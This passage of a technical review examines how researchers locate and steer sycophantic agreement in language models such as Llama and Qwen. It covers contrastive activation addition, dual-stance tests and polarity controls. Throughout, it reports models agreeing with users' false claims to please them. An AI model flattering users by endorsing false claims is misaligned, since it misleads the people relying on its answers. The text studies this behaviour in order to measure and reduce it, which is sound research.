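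An early signal for agreement in general would be a more promising candidate. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed separate directions for agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong. The two directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, with a cosine of about 0.99, but the cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that a steering direction for sycophancy captured agreement more generally.

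But Vennemeyer and colleagues' prompts always include a claim by the user, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", followed by a reply that repeats the number or gives a different one. The early signal may only reflect that the two numbers match, which would be irrelevant to a question like "Is the proposed answer correct?" when the user has made no claim.

The behaviour of the Llama models also makes it unlikely that a single component always favours agreement. Llama-3.1-8B often adopts a user's false opinion, yet Song and colleagues found that the same model leans towards "No" when no user has stated a view. Such a component would have to be outweighed in the second case. Comparing the opinion heads with the heads that attend more to "No" than to "Yes" would show whether the two groups overlap.

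A fuller test would use three versions of each yes/no question, in which the user calls the proposed answer right, calls it wrong, or gives no opinion. Averaging the results from the first two cancels s, so any remaining difference from the third would show that including an opinion changes the lean itself. Zeroing the opinion heads in the third version, under both "correct?" and "incorrect?", would show whether those heads contribute to b.

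## Steering vectors for agreement and disagreement

Disabling opinion heads is one way to make a model agree less. Researchers can also change how often it agrees without knowing which heads are responsible. They record the activations h at one layer when the model agrees and when it disagrees, subtract the averages, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

v = mean(h when agreeing) − mean(h when disagreeing), and h_new = h + α·v.

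This steering vector captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose that users always call the proposed answer right and that the question is always "Is it correct?" Agreeing then means answering "Yes", giving the verdict "correct" and siding with the user, all at once. If each of these adds its own direction to the activations when the model agrees and subtracts it when the model disagrees, then

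v = 2(e_word + e_verdict + e_user).

Adding v should increase agreement, but the increase could come from any of v's three parts. If users instead call the answer wrong in half the examples, agreeing with them means saying "No" and "incorrect" in that half. The first two parts then cancel, leaving only e_user.

### Contrastive activation addition

Much of this work builds on contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Later papers often cite it as Rimsky and colleagues. The method grew out of a 2023 blog post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, which includes an example of the training data. In the example, a user says that private firms have too much influence on language research, then asks whether the model agrees. The choices are "(A) Agree" and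 "(B) Disagree". One copy of the text ends with "(A)" and the other with "(B)", and the vector is the average difference in activations between such copies.

The copies in this pair differ by a single letter, which removes many accidental differences. But the letter A also stands for the word "Agree", for endorsing the claim and for siding with the user. Separating these requires other pairs, and swapping the letters only separates the letter A from the word "Agree".

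Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by answer letter. From about a third of the way through the network, they could also separate them by behaviour, and steering Llama 2 7B Chat worked best around layer 13 of 32. They tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each, and sycophancy responded poorly. In the 13B model, adding the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. For corrigibility, or willingness to let people correct the model, adding the vector raised the average probability from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

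The sycophancy vector moved free-form answers in the intended direction. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 rated the 7B model's sycophancy at 0.58 without steering, 1.26 with the vector added and 0.26 with it subtracted. Subtracting the vector also improved the 13B model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 0.02. These effects are too small to show much about what the vector represents.

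### Why balanced training data may not be enough

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 40 datasets in two models. They balanced the training pairs so that A and B each stood for the desired answer half the time, and did the same for "Yes" and "No" where the options used those words. They measured the effect by subtracting the other answer's logit from the desired answer's logit and calculating how fast this difference rose with the strength of the vector.

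On several datasets, the vector pushed almost half the inputs in the wrong direction. The effect often depended on which letter or word stood for the desired answer. Vectors generally worked better when that word was "Yes", though this varied widely between datasets. Neither letter had a consistent advantage.

A bias towards one word could have this result. Suppose each unit of a vector adds 0.4 to the logit difference in favour of the desired answer and 0.6 in favour of "Yes". The total effect is 1.0 when "Yes" is the desired answer and −0.2 when "No" is. On a balanced test set, the average effect is 0.4, but half the examples move the wrong way. Balancing the training pairs cancels the average difference between "Yes" and "No" in the activations, but later layers may still respond to the vector more strongly in favour of one word.

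The direction can also depend on how researchers collect the examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven types of prompt often produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour. Steering worked better when the difference vectors from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before steering.

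A steering vector's effect also depends on which answer the model already prefers. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector from correct minus wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B. On questions about social bias and safety, the vector gave more help to whichever answer the model already found more probable, even when that answer was wrong. If a model is mostly right on a test set, a vector that strengthens its existing preferences could therefore look like a vector for correctness.

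### Testing both sides of 25 topics

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan asked whether a vector that reduces sycophancy also reduces agreement with true statements. Buchan prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation and give its genuine opinion. The user then stated a view and asked, "Do you agree? YES or NO". Each of the 25 topics had two opposing views, such as "Cats are better pets than dogs" and "Dogs are better pets than cats", which Buchan tested in separate conversations. The topics ranged from taste to established facts, such as the shape of the Earth.

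The vector was the average activation for disagreement minus the average for agreement, taken at layer 8 of 32 just before the model answered. Buchan computed it from some of the topics and kept others for testing. Three hypotheses about such a vector make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Agreement on topics where the model endorses both sides | Agreement with correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| The vector reduces only sycophancy | Falls sharply | Stays the same |
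| The vector increases all disagreement equally | Falls | Falls by the same amount |
| The vector reduces agreement in general, but some kinds are more vulnerable | Falls | Falls by a different amount |

Without steering, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time on seven topics, including cats and dogs, tea and coffee, and city and country life. Average agreement on these topics was 93.2%, and steering reduced it by 88.9%. Agreement with correct facts started at 95.7% and fell by 14.3%. A vector that affected only sycophancy should not have changed agreement with facts, and one that reduced all agreement equally should have lowered both rates by similar amounts, since they started close together. Buchan therefore favours the third hypothesis.

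The 95.7% matches the average for five of the six facts. The sixth, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, started at only 55%, and agreement with all six facts together fell by 20%. This fact and "Vaccines do not cause autism" had the lowest starting rates and are the only two that contain "not". Some of the "NO" replies may have meant "No, they didn't", since "no" is ambiguous as an answer to a negative question.

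Testing only the false version of each fact would have missed the vector's damage to factual answers. The model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat, for example, so steering couldn't reduce that agreement much further.

### Could a constant push towards "NO" explain the results?

In Buchan's comparison, agreement rates fell more for opinions than for facts, but a vector that lowers the logit difference equally for both can produce the same pattern. For example, if the "YES" logit is 3 above the "NO" logit on an opinion and 7 above it on a fact, the model answers "YES" 95% of the time to the opinion and 99.9% of the time to the fact, a gap that is hard to detect in 20 trials. If the vector subtracts 5 from both differences, the rates become 12% and 88%. In this example, the fact looks more resistant only because the model was more certain about it before steering. Reporting the logit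 differences would show whether the vector had a larger effect on the opinions.

Results with other prompts also fit this explanation. Buchan applied the same vector at half strength to three opinion topics and three facts, with ten trials for each statement.

| Prompt | Agreement on opinions, before → after | Agreement with correct facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93.3% → 41.1% | 100% → 96.6% |
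| Neutral | 5.0% → 0% | 100% → 70.0% |
| Honest expert | 1.7% → 1.7% | 100% → 93.3% |

The neutral prompt presents the statement without saying that the user believes it. Buchan suggests that the casual prompt partly protects factual agreement from the vector. But if that prompt raises the logit of "YES" on every topic, "YES" starts with a larger margin over "NO" on the factual statements, and adding the same vector should change fewer answers.

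The vector's effect also varied predictably across topics. Buchan took the lower of the two agreement rates for each topic, which is high only if the model endorses both sides. This lower rate correlated with the effect of steering at 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of this correlation may be built in, because a topic with no agreement on one side has less agreement to lose. Zoos were an exception among the new topics. The model usually agreed both that they are unethical and that they are ethical, but steering reduced its agreement by only 24%, compared with a predicted 72%.

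Reversing the user's view doesn't separate deference from a preference for "YES". The user always endorses the statement, the question always asks about agreement, and "YES" always comes first and means agreement. In the formula with a term for the user's opinion, both o and q are therefore always +1, so

Δ = (b + u + s) + (w + c)·t.

Switching sides reverses t, the model's judgment of the content, and so separates it from the other terms. The lean towards the word, the preference for the affirmative verdict and the deference to the user remain combined in b + u + s. The neutral prompt shows that this model doesn't say "YES" to opinions under every framing, but it also removes the friendly persona, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the user's view.

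### A difference the vector could not target

Buchan next asked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Buchan compared the subspace spanned by the ten leading directions for agreement on the both-sides topics with the subspace spanned by the ten for agreement with correct facts. Their similarity is the average squared cosine of the angles between matched directions, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

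The similarity was 0.153, compared with an average of 0.317 when Buchan split the same activations into two random groups 500 times, so the two kinds of agreement vary along different directions. This difference could reflect the topics as much as the kind of agreement, because one group is about pets, drinks and seasons, the other is about vaccines, evolution and the Moon landing, and random splits mix these subjects. Splitting the opinion group into two sets by topic would provide a fairer baseline.

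The steering vector overlapped about equally with the two subspaces. The ten directions for the both-sides topics captured 31.4% of its squared length, and those for the facts captured 33.4%. Buchan concludes that the two groups can be told apart in the residual stream, but that this vector can't steer them separately. The activations also had similar sizes and spreads in both groups, so Buchan suspects that the explanation is either how the model processes the steering as it generates the answer, or individual heads whose signals mix in the residual stream.

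The failure is less surprising because Buchan built the vector by contrasting agreement with disagreement, not one kind of agreement with the other. Subtracting the average for factual agreement from the average for both-sides agreement would be a better attempt to target the difference, although both groups would need to cover the same topics.

The result also comes from one small model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and one way of building a vector. Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed with both sides of similar topics, but steering reduced that agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to test the method's specificity. In Llama, the two groups' reductions differed by 74.6 percentage points with the real vector and by 7.3 with a random direction. This rules out a general effect of disturbing the network, but not a push towards "NO", because a random direction would rarely favour either word strongly.

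### Separating sycophantic from genuine agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues report much better separation. They built vectors for agreeing with true claims (genuine agreement), agreeing with false ones (sycophantic agreement) and praising the user. They made each vector by comparing examples of that behaviour with all the others, using only questions whose answers the model reliably knew. The replies state an answer instead of "Yes" or "No", so the vectors can't depend on the word "Yes".

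In Qwen3-30B, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers and the other behaviours by at most 1.0. The vector for genuine agreement changed its target by 8.7 points and the others by at most 0.4. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 7.1 and 0.6 for sycophantic agreement, and 7.6 and 2.2 for genuine agreement.

Much of this selectivity could come from the model's agreement rates before steering, when it agreed with essentially all the true claims and none of the false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic vector and subtracted the genuine one. A vector for agreement in general would also have looked selective in both tests, because adding it can't raise agreement with true claims above 100%, and subtracting it can't lower agreement with false claims below zero.

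The geometry described earlier, in which the two agreement vectors start out almost identical and become nearly perpendicular, has a similar complication. Write a for the direction that separates all agreement from all disagreement, and x for the part that depends on whether the claim and the reply are correct. If the four combinations of true or false claim and agreement or disagreement are equally common, the genuine vector is proportional to a + x and the sycophantic one to a − x. Their inner product is

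(a + x) · (a − x) = |a|² − |x|².

The vectors a + x and a − x are perpendicular when a and x have equal length, even though both contain all of a. If a and x are themselves perpendicular, x is about 7% as long as a at the early cosine of 0.99 and about 93% as long at the later cosine of 0.07. On this reading, a general agreement signal can remain while the model adds information about correctness to it.

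Better evidence comes from TruthfulQA questions on which the model often agreed with false claims. At a high steering strength, adding the sycophantic vector raised agreement with false claims from 49.8% to 52.7% of replies, while agreement with true claims went from 6.2% to 6.3%. Adding the genuine vector raised agreement with true claims to 9.1% and with false claims to 50.7%. Neither rate was at its limit, so the two kinds of agreement seem to be separable to some extent, but the effects are small.

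Praise is easier to separate. The praise vector was nearly perpendicular to both agreement vectors throughout Qwen3-30B. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with this vector changed praise by 38.8 points on average and the other behaviours by at most 7.9.

Depth may explain part of the disagreement with Buchan. Selective steering in Qwen3-30B began around layer 20 of 48, while Buchan steered a quarter of the way through Llama, where the model might not yet have separated the two kinds of agreement. But Buchan's vector also reduced factual agreement at layer 16, halfway through the network, so the choice of examples probably matters as well.

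The similarity between vectors for different kinds of agreement also varies between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions after a user pushed back. The vectors for these behaviours had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 59 percentage points over the range of strengths tested, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. Using both vectors together lowered sycophancy on opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single vector built from mixed examples. A vector that works for one kind of agreement in one model may therefore need rebuilding for another kind or another model.

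### Removing a preference for the first or last option

SteerFair targets a different source of bias. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*, designed it to remove a model's preference for options in particular positions, without labelled answers. For a yes/no question, it works as follows:

1. Write each question with "yes or no" and with "no or yes".
2. Add the first option as the answer in both versions, whether or not it is right. Make a second set with the last option as the answer.
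3. Record the output of each attention head at the last token and use PCA to find the main direction of variation in each set.
4. Make the two directions perpendicular and average them.
5. Subtract a multiple of the average from selected heads while the model answers new questions, then rescale the result to its original length.

The researchers tested it on two yes/no tasks about images. In one, Visual Genome Relation, the model judges whether a caption such as "The cow is eating the grass" is correct. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the two option orders.

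| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Spread, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | 71.0% → 71.5% | 0.126 → 0.054 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 52.6% → 52.1% | 0.151 → 0.060 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 51.4% → 50.3% | 0.242 → 0.006 |

On MME, the other yes/no task, the spread nearly disappeared in LLaVA and IDEFICS but hardly changed in InstructBLIP. Directions from one task sometimes worked on the other, reducing LLaVA's spread on the captions to 0.015, but they lowered InstructBLIP's MME score from 1,176 to 844.

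These results don't rule out a lean toward "Yes" or "No", though. Half of the captions are correct, so a model that always says "Yes" would score 50% with no spread, which is close to InstructBLIP's result after the correction.

It is also unclear whether the direction SteerFair removes represents only position. The answer is the first option in every example in the first set, and ordinary PCA first subtracts the average, which removes anything the examples share. The remaining variation includes the difference between "yes" and "no" answers, so SteerFair may remove some of the preference for a word along with the preference for a position.

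### Controls for a polarity vector

To find out what a vector for agreement or disagreement changes, researchers should test it with both question polarities and with users on both sides. Each kind of vector has a different pattern of effects across these tests. The table shows whether each kind should raise (+) or lower (−) the logit of "Yes" relative to "No". The last column is a made-up example.

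| Question | User calls the answer | Acts on the word "Yes" | Acts on the verdict "correct" | Acts on deference to the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "correct?" | right | + | + | + | 1.6 |
| "correct?" | wrong | + | + | − | 0.8 |
| "incorrect?" | right | + | − | − | 0.4 |
| "incorrect?" | wrong | + | − | + | 1.2 |

Averaging the example values with the signs in each column gives 1.0 for the word, 0.2 for the verdict and 0.4 for deference. Most of the vector's effect is therefore a push towards "Yes", although the first row alone would suggest a strong vector for agreement. Every row should include equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a version without a user opinion would show whether the vector also changes the model's default.

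The test also needs the balanced letter labels described earlier. With these labels, a vector that acts only on the word "Yes" should have no consistent effect, while one that favours affirmation should make whichever letter means yes more likely.

For topics without a right answer, the test must include both stances, as in Buchan's study. For factual topics, it should include true statements that the model already accepts.

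Another useful comparison is with a constant added directly to one answer's logit. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that never recognised contradictions and always answered "entailment". A late-layer vector seemed to fix this, but it also made the model wrongly answer "contradiction" on entailment questions, lowering accuracy on them from 99.6% to 40.4%. On three other reasoning tests, the vector gave the same accuracy as a constant added to the label's logit. Adding the vector only at the answer label had the full effect, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning had none.

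However, Yuan and Vlachos report inconsistent results for different steering strengths. They write that no strength corrected the contradictions without harming the other answers, but they also list perfect accuracy at several lower strengths. A fair comparison should therefore match the vector and the constant at several strengths and check whether the vector ever does better.

Unrelated questions can also help check whether a vector pushes the model towards "yes" in general. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added concept vectors to Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. As a control, the paper added the same vectors while asking other questions that the model normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. For a polarity vector, these questions should include some that the model only narrowly answers "no".
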